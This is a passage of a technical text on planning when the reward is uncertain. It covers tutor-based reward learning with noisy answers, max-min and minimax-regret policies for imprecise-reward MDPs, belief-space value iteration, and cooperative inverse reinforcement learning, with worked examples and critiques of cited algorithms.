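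Repeating a question helps only if the mistakes are independent. A tutor who misunderstands a lottery will probably misunderstand it the same way each time. Asking different questions that bear on the same reward is a better check. These can include questions whose answers the constraints already imply, which the original algorithm never asks.

### A model of the tutor's mistakes

Weng and colleagues replace the constraints with a model of how likely each answer is. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the tutor prefers x to y with probability

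P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c (x − y)·r)).

The number c measures the tutor's precision. At c = 0 the answers are coin tosses, and as c grows they approach those of a perfect tutor. Mistakes are more common when the comparison is closer to a tie. With c = 5, the tutor with w = 0.95 gets the first question in the running example wrong about 1% of the time, while the tutor with w = 0.6 gets the question in the third sweep wrong about 40% of the time.

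The planner estimates r by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that maximise the sum of log P(winner ≻ loser) over all answers so far. Multiplying r by a constant and dividing c by the same constant leaves every probability unchanged, so the method fixes c and rescales the rewards after the fit. A wrong answer lowers the likelihood of the true reward, but enough correct answers can outweigh it.

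Whether the planner should ask depends on how certain the reward estimates are. Weng and colleagues measure this with the bootstrap. They draw many random samples, with replacement, from the list of answers and fit the rewards to each sample. The spread of the fits gives an interval for every reward. The planner computes the lowest and highest values of P(x ≻ y) that these intervals allow. If the lowest is above 1/2, it chooses x. If the highest is below 1/2, it chooses y. Otherwise, it asks the tutor and fits the model again.

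This procedure is unreliable at first. After a single answer, every bootstrap sample consists of that answer alone, so all the fits are identical and the intervals have zero width. The planner would then treat an estimate based on one comparison as certain. It therefore needs a batch of initial answers before it can use the intervals.

Weng and colleagues built the model into Q-learning, so the transition probabilities can be unknown too. The learner stores a count vector Q̄(s,a) for each action and the action B(s) that currently looks best in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving a reward with class vector ē and arriving in s′, it updates

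Q̄(s,a) ← Q̄(s,a) + α [ ē + γ Q̄(s′,B(s′)) − Q̄(s,a) ],

with a step size α. If a is not the current best action, the learner compares its new vector only with that of B(s). If a is the current best, its vector may have become worse, so the learner compares it with the vectors of all the other actions.

They tested the method on random MDPs with 5 actions, γ = 0.95 and 100,000 steps, again averaging over 20 runs. The learner had to ask the tutor about 8% to 20% of the comparisons and used the fitted model for the rest. The tutor's share rose with the number of reward classes and slightly with the number of states. On average, the learner's estimated values differed from those of a learner that always asked the tutor by less than 1% of the largest single reward.

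Each step requires at least one comparison, so asking the tutor about 8% of the comparisons in 100,000 steps means at least 8,000 questions, while the planners with known transitions needed fewer than 200. One reason is that the vectors in Q-learning change slightly at every step, so the same close comparisons keep recurring. The tests show that the fitted model can replace most of the tutor's answers. But Weng and colleagues don't state how often the simulated tutor was wrong, so we can't tell from the tests how many mistakes the method can withstand.

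The answer model does not depend on Q-learning, so a planner that knows the transition probabilities can use it in its sweeps. The error from an early wrong choice then shrinks by a factor of γ per sweep, like any error in the value table, and the reward estimate can recover because no answer is final. If the estimate converges to the true reward, the result for nonstationary value iteration applies and the values converge too. But the planner stops asking once its intervals no longer include a tie, and if the intervals are wrong then, it gets no more answers to correct them.

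## Plans that limit the worst-case loss while the reward is narrowed down

A tutor may stop answering before the reward is settled, while the robot still has to deliver parcels. The planner must then choose a policy knowing only that the true reward lies in an admissible set R, usually a polytope. This problem is called an imprecise-reward MDP. To limit the worst case, the planner can judge each policy by its lowest value over all rewards in R, or by the most it could lose compared with the best policy for the true reward. The second criterion usually gives better plans but requires far more computation.

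### Planning for the lowest rewards

The max-min criterion picks the policy with the highest value under the least favourable reward in R. Ordinary value iteration can find it if each reward r(s,a) lies between bounds l(s,a) and u(s,a), and any combination of values within the bounds is possible. A policy's value is the sum of f(s,a)·r(s,a), where f(s,a) is its discounted count for action a in state s. These counts are never negative, so every policy does worst when all rewards are at their lower ends. Hence

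max_π min_r V^π_r = max_π V^π_l,

and value iteration with the reward l computes the right-hand side, with the usual contraction factor and stopping rule. If w can be anything from 0 to 1 in the running example, l sets it to 0. The planner then goes to s1, which guarantees 9.

Backups also remain valid when the transition probabilities are uncertain, provided the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, because each backup can use the worst distribution for its own state and action. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study the case where each probability may differ from its estimate by up to a fixed amount. They prove that, for a fixed γ, policy iteration finds the exact max-min solution in a number of operations polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

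The argument fails when rewards share parameters. Suppose a process alternates between states A and B, with reward w in A and 1 − w in B, where w is between 0 and 1. Starting from A, its value is (0.9 + 0.1w)/0.19, which is at least 4.74. A backup that takes the worst reward in each state separately uses w = 0 in A and w = 1 in B, which gives a value of 0. The planner would then choose a safe alternative with a reward of 0.1 per step, whose value is only 1.

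The lower-end method needs R to contain a single reward function that is lowest everywhere. A ranking of the classes alone meets this condition, but the result is crude because all the middle classes get the value of the worst one, so a late parcel counts as much as a scratched floor. Once a tutor adds comparisons, R may no longer contain such a function. Suppose there are four classes, with r1 = 0 and r4 = 1, and the tutor says that r2 and r3 together are at least as good as r1 and r4 together. Then r2 can be as low as 0 and r3 as low as 0.5, but not both at once, because their sum must be at least 1. The planner can still find the max-min plan with a linear program over the counts f, without backups.

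### Measuring the loss instead of the value

Max-min planning can give up a lot of reward. Suppose w lies between 0.85 and 1. Staying guarantees 8.5 and going guarantees 9, so the planner chooses going. But going can earn up to 1 less than the best policy, while staying can earn at most 0.5 less.

Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan for the same reward. Let V_r be the optimal value under reward r, averaged over the possible starting states, and write r·f for the value of a plan with counts f. The plan's maximum regret is

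MR(f) = max over r in R of (V_r − r·f),

and the minimax regret is the smallest MR(f) that any plan achieves. Leonard Savage suggested the criterion in 1954, though he did not endorse it. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, and Regan, working with Craig Boutilier, applied it to MDPs with unknown rewards.

In the running example with w anywhere from 0 to 1, the losses are as follows.

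| Plan in s0 | Value | Loss if w = 0 | Loss if w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10w | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Go at once | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always stay with probability 0.1, otherwise go at once | 8.1 + w | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the planner stays with probability p, it loses 9p when w = 0 and 1 − p when w = 1. The two losses are equal at p = 0.1, and any other p makes one of them larger.

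A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state is enough when the reward is known, but here every such policy has a maximum regret of at least 1. The mixture has the count vector (0.9, 1, 8.1). Two other policies have the same count vector, and therefore the same value for every w. One stays exactly once before going, which requires no coin toss, and the other stays with probability 10/19 at every step.

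### Why regret does not split into backups

For a fixed reward, regret can be written recursively because it is the expected discounted sum of the discrepancies Φ(sₜ,aₜ), the losses from single actions. If value iteration used this recursion and let an adversary choose the worst reward in each backup, the adversary could change the reward from step to step instead of keeping it fixed.

In the plan that stays once and then goes, staying has its largest discrepancy, 0.9, when w = 0. Going has its largest discrepancy, 1, when w = 1, which becomes 0.9 after one step of discounting. The backups add these to get 1.8, twice the plan's true maximum regret, because they use w = 0 for the first action and w = 1 for the second. Mixing plans does not help against an adversary that can change w between actions. The best plan by this calculation is to go at once, with a regret of 1.

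Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, base an algorithm on this recursion, for problems in which the process eventually reaches a goal. They claim that it finds the exact minimax regret if the uncertainties of different state-action pairs are independent. The running example is a counterexample, and it fits their setting if the discount is read as a 10% chance of ending at each step. Only one reward is uncertain, so independence holds trivially, but the recursion gives 1 instead of 0.9. The losses can be dependent even when the rewards are independent, because the loss from going depends on the optimal value, which the reward for staying affects.

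Rigter and colleagues say that the result is an overestimate when the uncertainties are dependent. They reduce the overestimate by letting the adversary change the model only every n steps, which takes more computation as n grows.

Computing the maximum regret is difficult even for a single plan. Each policy's value is linear in r, and V_r is the maximum of these values, so V_r is convex in r, and so is the regret V_r − r·f. A convex function on a polytope is largest at a corner, but it can have many local maxima, and 50 rewards with independent intervals give 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵. Xu and Mannor proved that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Max-min planning over the same polytope avoids this difficulty because the value r·f of a fixed plan is linear in r.

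### Finding the plan by adding constraints

Regan's method writes the problem as a linear program with far too many constraints and generates only the ones it needs. The unknowns are the counts f and a number δ:

minimise δ, subject to r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every policy g and every reward r in R.

The counts must also belong to an actual policy. If α(s) is the probability of starting in s, this means that

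Σₐ f(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) f(s′,a′) for every state s,

with the second sum over all s′ and a′. Dividing f(s,a) by the total count for s gives the probability with which the plan takes a in s, and this is where the 10/19 comes from.

The method alternates between two steps:

1. A master program minimises δ using only the constraints found so far, each of which consists of a reward and its best policy. With fewer constraints than the full problem, its δ can only be too low.
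2. A subproblem takes the resulting plan f and finds the reward in R under which it loses the most. This loss is MR(f). If it equals δ, the plan is optimal. Otherwise the reward and its best policy become a new constraint.

The true minimax regret always lies between the master's δ and MR(f). In the running example, suppose the planner starts with only the constraint for w = 0. The master program returns the plan to go at once, with δ = 0. The subproblem finds a loss of 1 at w = 1, so the planner adds the constraint for w = 1. The master program then returns the mixture with δ = 0.9, and the subproblem finds no larger loss, so the search ends.

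The Bellman equation comes back in the subproblem, because the adversary's policy has to be optimal for the reward it chooses. Regan uses a mixed-integer program for this, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1:

maximise Σ α(s)V(s) − r·f, subject to
Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′),
Q(s,a) ≤ V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + (1 − I(s,a))·M,

where r is in R, M is a large constant, and I(s,a) is 1 for exactly one action in each state and 0 for the others. For the action with I = 1, both inequalities together force V(s) = Q(s,a). For the other actions M makes the upper limit harmless. V(s) is therefore the value of the best action.

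This program has one 0-or-1 variable I per state-action pair, and exact solutions were practical only for small MDPs. A faster, relaxed version lets I take fractional values. V is then no longer a true optimal value, but the reward r that the program finds is still admissible, so the planner can solve the ordinary MDP for r and use the result as a constraint. In tests on random MDPs, the minimax regret computed this way was off by well under 10% on average. But because the search may miss the worst reward, it gives only a lower bound on the regret and can't certify that a plan is safe. The optimum of the relaxed program is an upper bound, but M can make it very loose.

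### Choosing the next question

The current solution also indicates what to ask. Regan uses bound queries, which ask whether r(s,a) is at least b. A simple strategy picks the reward with the widest interval and sets b to the midpoint. The better strategy, called "current solution", weights each interval by how much the reward matters now. It picks the state-action pair with the largest

max{ f(s,a), g(s,a) } × (width of the interval for r(s,a)),

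where f belongs to the minimax-regret plan and g to the adversary's policy. If neither policy ever takes action a in state s, the weight is zero and the planner doesn't ask about it.

The algorithm computes the plan and its maximum regret, and stops if the regret is small enough. Otherwise it asks a question about the reward, removes from R the rewards that the answer rules out, and repeats. In the running example, only w is unknown. If w lies between l and u, with l < 0.9 < u, the maximum regret is A = 9 − 10l for staying, B = 10u − 9 for going, and AB/(A + B) for the best mixture of the two. The table shows the mixture's maximum regret after each answer.

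| Answers so far | True w = 0.6 | True w = 0.9 | True w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

If a loss of 0.1 is acceptable, the planner needs 2, 5 and 4 questions, while interactive value iteration with the same tolerance needs 2, 50 and 50. The exact tie at w = 0.9 matters little here because a wrong choice near a tie causes almost no loss. Asking about midpoints is still not ideal, since a first question about 0.9 would settle the choice at once.

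### How many questions it took

Regan tested the strategies on 20 random MDPs with γ = 0.95, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution strategy, the maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50, so roughly half of the questions were needed only to prove it.

With the current-solution strategy, the planner learned little about the reward as a whole, and the intervals kept 67.8% of their original total length. It asked no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones. Asking about the widest interval instead cut the total to 15.6% of the original but reduced the regret more slowly.

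A second test used the server-allocation problem, which has 900 state-action pairs. After 200 questions, the maximum regret and the actual loss were both almost zero. The planner had asked about 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% when it planned by max-min and chose questions in the same way. Regan used the fractional program here, so the near-zero maximum regret is an estimate without a strict guarantee.

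In the random MDPs, the regret-based planner soon did better than the max-min planner even on guaranteed value, the quantity that max-min maximises. Its questions shrank the set of admissible rewards more, which made up for its not maximising guaranteed value directly. In all these tests, a program with a fixed true reward answered the questions.

### Preparing the policies that could be optimal

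The slow step is the search for the adversary's reward and policy. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, do most of this work before the first question. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward in R. (Convex-hull value iteration searches for the same policies.) The adversary always chooses a nondominated policy, so a planner that has the full set Γ of these policies can solve one small linear program for each policy g in Γ, maximising r·g − r·f over R. On small random MDPs, this took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer program.

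The πWitness algorithm builds Γ by starting with the optimal policy for some reward. It then takes each stored policy, changes one action in one state for a single step, and uses a linear program to look for a reward in R under which the resulting counts give a higher value than every stored policy. If it finds one, it solves the MDP for that reward and stores the optimal policy. The search can't stop before Γ is complete, because if Γ is incomplete, there is a reward for which the best stored policy is not optimal, and some single change of action improves on that policy.

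The size of Γ depends much more on the number of reward parameters than on the number of states. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average size of Γ from 3.5 to 11.3 policies. The table shows averages over 20 MDPs with 64 states.

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
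| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A small part of Γ is often enough. Suppose that for every reward in R, the best stored policy is within η of the optimal value. Restricting the adversary to the stored policies then understates any plan's maximum regret by at most η. Regan and Boutilier prove that minimizing this computed regret gives a plan whose true maximum regret is within 2η of the minimum, but the bound can be tightened to η. If the chosen plan's computed regret is m, its true maximum regret is at most m + η, and m can't exceed the true minimax regret because the restricted adversary has fewer policies to choose from. With 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the error in the minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, and each regret computation then took less than half a second.

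πWitness does not supply η, so stopping it early leaves the error unknown. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), solve this with an algorithm that measures the error as it goes. The stored policies divide R into regions, one for each policy, in which that policy is the best of those stored. Within a region, the value of the stored policy is linear in r and the optimal value is convex, so the error is largest at a corner of the region. The algorithm solves the MDP at all the corners, stores the optimal policy for the one with the largest error, and repeats. In the running example with only "go" stored, the region runs from w = 0 to w = 1, with errors 0 and 1 at its ends. After "stay" is added, the regions meet at w = 0.9 and the error is zero at all three corners, so the set is complete.

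Each answer from the user shrinks R, so some stored policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward. The planner drops them and uses the freed space for new ones, which it can compute while the user thinks about the next question. The planner stops once the computed regret plus η is below the acceptable loss.

Regan and Boutilier tried this on the dementia-assistance problem with 12 reward parameters, storing fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies and allowing ten seconds of computation per answer. The planner cut the bound on its loss to 20% of the initial level after about 12 questions and found an optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed set of policies, the same cut took almost 35 questions, and the bound stalled at about 18% after roughly 40 because further answers could not remove the error η.

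Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, speed up the construction of Γ. The condition that no action improves on policy π is a set of linear inequalities in r, at most one per state and action, and together they describe the exact region in which π is optimal. The algorithm finds this region for one policy, uses a linear program to step just across each of its boundaries, solves the MDP there, and continues from every new policy until it has visited all the regions. πWitness compares each candidate with all the stored policies, so its work per policy increases as Γ grows. Here the work per policy stays the same, and the total time is linear in the size of Γ. (The step across a boundary has a fixed small length, so it could jump over an extremely thin region.)

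An approximate version follows random straight lines through R. On MDPs with 64 states, four reward parameters and about 10,700 nondominated policies, it reached a regret error below 10% in 19 seconds, while πWitness took 147. But it stored 575 policies, compared with 56 for πWitness, because it does not search for the most useful ones first. The extra policies slow the regret computation between questions.

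### What the certificate covers

At any point in the questioning, the planner can provide a policy and the most that policy could lose. Interactive value iteration can't provide a maximum loss until its sweeps end. Suppose the tutor in the running example leaves after the first answer, which showed only that w is at least 0.474. Interactive value iteration currently chooses "stay", which could lose 4.26. The best mixture for the same admissible set can lose at most 0.81. A regret computation can therefore still help a planner that uses comparison questions if it has to stop early.

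The certificate is guaranteed only if the answers are correct, because a wrong answer can rule out the true reward here too. It also covers only the expected loss from the given starting distribution, so the loss from an unlikely starting state can be much larger.

Bound queries can also be posed as lotteries, but the user still has to judge a single immediate reward separately from what it leads to. Regan points out that people may confuse the two and call a state good because good states follow it. An operator might rate a trip to the charging station highly because of the deliveries it makes possible. The planner would then count the benefit of those deliveries twice.

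Users may find it more natural to give advice about actions. In *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Benavent and Zanuttini (2018) let a simulated user name the best action in a state, which the planner can add to the mixed-integer program by setting I(s,a) to 1. They compared this with bound queries on random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, where two thirds of the states had rewards anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Over ten rounds, bound queries reduced the maximum regret much more, but advice reduced the loss under the user's actual reward faster. A plan may therefore improve quickly while its worst-case guarantee stays weak, so the choice depends on whether the user wants a good plan soon or a guarantee. Fewer than ten pieces of advice, each given after seeing the planner's latest policy, also worked better than an average of 17 given all at once.

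Minimax regret gives an unlikely reward the same weight as a likely one. If the planner has probabilities for the rewards, it can instead maximise the average value, but it then loses the worst-case guarantee.

### Preparing several policies

Sometimes the reward becomes known just before the plan starts, but too late to design and approve a new policy. For example, a hospital may have to validate each treatment protocol in advance. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, ask which k policies to prepare so that whichever is best for the true model loses as little as possible. They consider a finite list of MDPs that can differ in rewards and transitions, and allow only deterministic policies that depend on the current state.

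This problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. The exact algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways to divide the MDPs into k groups, and for each group it searches over policies that all the members can share. It can discard many divisions early because adding an MDP to a group never lowers the group's minimax regret. With a single policy (k = 1), KAPS found solutions as good as those of existing methods and proved optimality substantially more often.

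Across their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to almost zero. In the running example, the best single policy of the permitted kind is to go at once, which has a regret of 1. Preparing both "stay" and "go" reduces the regret to zero, and the user only has to say whether w is above 0.9.

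## Value iteration over beliefs about the reward

A planner that assigns probabilities to the possible rewards can plan for its future learning. It treats the reward parameter θ as a hidden, constant part of the state. A single Bellman equation then covers both a trip down a corridor, which changes the planner's location, and a tutor's answer, which changes its beliefs about θ.

This problem can be modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the planner sees only observations that depend on the state. Here the planner sees s but not θ. After each action a, it also gets an observation z, such as an answer or something a person does. It knows the probability P(z|s,a,θ) of each observation. Its belief b assigns a probability b(θ) to every possible θ. By Bayes' rule, the new belief b′ after observing z is proportional to b(θ)·P(z|s,a,θ). The next state s′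 carries no information about θ, because the transition probabilities don't depend on it.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The current state and belief contain everything from the past that matters for the future. The optimal values therefore satisfy

V(s,b) = maxₐ { Σ b(θ) r_θ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) P(z|s,a,b) V(s′,b′) },

where the first sum runs over θ, the second over s′ and z, and P(z|s,a,b) is the average of P(z|s,a,θ) under the belief. A question to the tutor is one more action, with its cost as a negative reward.

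The contraction proof for ordinary value iteration still works, because the rewards, the updated beliefs and their probabilities don't depend on the values in the table. Sweeps therefore converge geometrically and the usual stopping rule holds, but the table now needs an entry for each of infinitely many beliefs.

After a finite number of sweeps, the value function still has a finite description. A conditional plan specifies the first action and, for every observation, the plan to follow next. Let α(s,θ) be the value of such a plan from state s if the true parameter is θ. The plan's value under belief b is Σ b(θ)α(s,θ), which is linear in b. There are finitely many n-step plans, and the optimal n-step value is the maximum of their linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex in b, as Sondik showed in 1971.

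In the running example, suppose w is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that a tutor reveals w after watching the first "stay". Three plans matter in s0.

| Plan | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 1 | Value under the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Always stay | 0 | 10 | 10p |
| Stay once, then follow the tutor | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 + 1.9p |

The last plan is never worse than always staying, so V(s0,p) is the larger of 9 and 8.1 + 1.9p. The two lines cross at p = 0.474.

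Because the value function is convex, free information cannot lower the expected value. The belief before an answer is the probability-weighted average of the beliefs that could follow it, and a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values. The value function is still convex with an infinite horizon, because a limit of convex functions is convex, although representing it may require infinitely many vectors.

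### When the mean reward is enough

Suppose no further information about θ will arrive. The planner then has to choose one policy for all θ, and the counts f(s,a) of that policy are the same whatever θ is. Its average value is

Σ b(θ) Σ f(s,a) r_θ(s,a) = Σ f(s,a) r̄(s,a),

where r̄(s,a) is the mean of r_θ(s,a) under the belief. So every policy's average value equals its value under the mean reward, and ordinary value iteration with r̄ finds the best one. How widely the belief spreads around that mean makes no difference. This justifies a form of certainty equivalence, with the mean as the estimate.

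In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues state this result for a robot that has finished learning, extending one by Ramachandran and Amir (2007). Their theorem uses the reward at the mean of θ, which equals the mean reward only if the reward is linear in θ, as it is in their examples. If the reward were θ² and θ were uniform on 0 to 1, the mean reward would be 1/3, but the reward at the mean θ would be 1/4.

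The proof fails once the plan can respond to information about θ, because the counts then depend on θ too, and the average of counts times rewards no longer equals the counts times the average reward. In the example with the tutor, let p = 0.7. Under the mean reward, staying is worth 7 and going is worth 9, so a planner that uses the mean goes immediately. The best plan is to stay once and listen, which is worth 9.43. In this example, planning for the mean reward is wrong for every p between 0.474 and 0.9.

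### What a question is worth

Now let w be uniform on 0 to 1. Going is worth 9, and staying is worth 5 on average. A planner that knew w would go for w below 0.9 and stay otherwise, which is worth

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 9.05

on average. All possible answers together are therefore worth at most 0.05, and the planner should not pay more than that for them. A minimax-regret planner with the same range of w starts from a possible loss of 0.9 and has much more reason to ask, because it ignores how rarely a loss occurs.

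The value of a single question depends on its threshold c. If the tutor says whether w exceeds c, and the planner then acts on the new mean, the gain is (1−c)(5c−4) for c above 0.8 and zero otherwise. The gain is the full 0.05 at c = 0.9. It is zero at c = 0.5 because the mean of w is only 0.75 even after a "yes", so the planner goes anyway.

But a question with no value on its own can lead to a useful one. Suppose the tutor can only say whether w lies above the midpoint of the remaining interval. After a "yes" at 0.5 and at 0.75, going is still the better choice. A third "yes", at 0.875, raises the mean to 0.9375, and staying becomes better by 0.375. The probability of three "yes" answers is 1/8, so the series of questions has an expected value of 0.047. The planner stops at the first "no" and asks 1.75 questions on average, so the series is worth asking if the penalty per question is less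 than about 0.027. A planner that looks only one question ahead would never start the series, but value iteration over beliefs finds it after enough sweeps.

### Why exact solution does not scale

An exact backup has to build every plan that could be best for some belief. For each action, it creates a new vector for every way of assigning one old vector to each observation. With A actions, Z observations and N old vectors, there are up to A·N^Z new vectors. With two actions and three observations, a single initial vector can grow to 2, 16, 8,192 and then about 1.1 trillion vectors over four backups.

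Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, report that if vectors that are never best are deleted, the number of vectors often seems to grow exponentially with the horizon, compared with doubly exponentially in the worst case. They consider exact solutions infeasible beyond a few dozen states. Better programming is unlikely to change this, because exact POMDP planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The vectors are also long. Eight unrelated rewards with ten possible values each give 100 million values of θ, and every vector needs an entry for each of them in every state.

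One way out is posterior sampling, in which the planner draws a single reward from its belief and plans for that. Point-based value iteration keeps the Bellman equation over beliefs but solves it only at a finite set B of beliefs. A backup at a belief b takes three steps:

1. For each action and each observation, find the stored vector that is best at the belief that would follow.
2. Add these vectors, weighted and discounted as in the Bellman equation, to the immediate reward. This gives one new vector per action.
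3. Keep the vector with the highest value at b.

The algorithm stores at most one vector per belief in B, so the time for a sweep stays polynomial. Between rounds of sweeps, it adds new beliefs to B, for example by simulating actions and observations from the old ones. If the initial values are low enough, the result is a lower bound on the true value, because leaving out a vector can only lower the maximum.

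Pineau and colleagues bound the error by how densely B covers the possible beliefs. Let δ_B be the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one in B, where the distance adds up the absolute differences in all probabilities. Consider a belief b′ and its nearest neighbour b in B. Let α be the vector kept for b, and α′ the omitted vector that would be best at b′. Since α is at least as good as α′ at b, the error at b′ is

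α′·b′ − α·b′ ≤ (α′ − α)·(b′ − b) ≤ δ_B (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ).

The last step holds because the values of any two plans differ by at most (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ). This is the error from one backup. Later backups shrink it by γ each time, as in the recursion for nonstationary value iteration, so the total error is at most

δ_B (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ)².

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound requires δ_B = 0.001 for an error of 0.1. For two possible rewards, that takes about 1,000 beliefs, and each further possible reward multiplies the number by hundreds or more. But the bound can be very loose. In the tutor example, the beliefs p = 0 and p = 0.7 give the exact value for every p, because only two vectors are ever best.

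Only beliefs that the planner can reach need to be close to B, which makes the condition easier to meet. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) notes that practical algorithms don't spread their beliefs evenly, so a bound based on spacing describes them poorly.

*Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) still uses this method, but starts the vectors from the values the planner would have if it could see the hidden state. This speeds up convergence, but those values are too high, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The sweeps stop when the best action at every sampled belief has stayed the same for a fixed number of sweeps, or when the computing budget runs out. As with a known reward, a policy that has stopped changing may still be suboptimal.

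### A person who knows the reward and acts too

So far the observations have come from a tutor whose behaviour the planner takes as given. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot act in the same MDP and receive the same reward. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with a prior over θ that both know, and each sees the other's actions. Researchers now usually call such models assistance games.

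Because the person and the robot want the same reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot, even when this lowers her immediate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1−θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, a person who considers only her own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At those limits, counting both turns, 92 items of the better kind are worth as much as 51 of each.

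We can compute an optimal pair of policies by imagining a coordinator who doesn't know θ and instructs both players. At every step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that lists one action for each θ. The person applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns something about θ from her action. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden states are the pairs (s,θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can achieve the value of any pair of policies, and that some optimal pair uses only the current state and the robot's belief. This is much simpler than the general problem of two agents with different information, where each would have to reason about the other's whole history.

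A practical drawback of the reduction is the number of choices it gives the coordinator. If the person has H actions and θ has K possible values, there are H^K rules, and each can be combined with any action of the robot.

### A cheaper backup

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing the rules. When a backup evaluates a plan of the robot, it already knows how the robot will respond to each action h of the person. The person knows θ, so she can work out her best action directly. If the robot takes action a now and follows plan σ(h) after seeing h, the value of the whole plan σ is

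α_σ(s,θ) = r_θ(s) + γ maxₕ Σ P(s′|s,h,a) α_σ(h)(s′,θ).

To see that this loses nothing, let F(θ,h) be the value if the person does h when the parameter is θ. A rule δ can choose a different action for each θ, so

max_δ Σ b(θ) F(θ,δ(θ)) = Σ b(θ) maxₕ F(θ,h).

Evaluating the left side requires a search through H^K rules, while evaluating the right side requires only K separate choices among H actions. Exchanging the maximum and the sum therefore reduces the time and memory needed for one step of value iteration by a factor on the order of H^K. Convex-hull value iteration used the same exchange.

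In the test problem, a person and a robot prepare ingredients for a meal, and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and the option to wait, each of them has three actions. With six possible recipes, there are 729 rules for choosing the person's action based on the recipe, and combining these with the robot's actions gives 2,187 joint actions. The new backup reduces this to the robot's three actions. The table shows the measured times for solving the two-ingredient problem exactly.

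| Recipes | Standard backup | Modified backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified method is about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. For both methods, running time grows much faster with the number of ingredients than with the number of recipes, because a plan still needs a continuation for every action the person could take.

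The same change works in approximate methods. Malik and colleagues extend the error bound of point-based value iteration to the modified version, and they prove that a modified tree search converges to the optimal value if it explores enough. In the solutions, the person often signals which recipe she wants. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, which a sandwich doesn't need, and if she wants a sandwich, she waits. A robot that assumed she was cooking as if alone failed to finish the right recipe up to half the time.

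Malik and colleagues also allow for a person who makes mistakes. They replace the maximum over h with an average over a model of her choices, such as choosing h with probability proportional to exp(β·value of h). The proof of optimality relies on the maximum, so it does not cover this version. Suppose β = 1 and her two actions lead to values of 0 and 10. On average she gets 9.9995. If the robot improves its response to the worse action so that this action leads to 5, she chooses it more often and the average falls to 9.97. A plan that is worse for every θ can therefore be the better continuation, but the algorithm deletes such plans.

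The backup can also stop being a contraction. Suppose her two actions have values 7 and 10 in one table and 6.9 and 10.1 in another. The tables differ by 0.1, but after a backup with γ = 0.9 the results differ by 0.105. So the theory above guarantees neither convergence nor optimality for a noisy person.

### AssistanceZero

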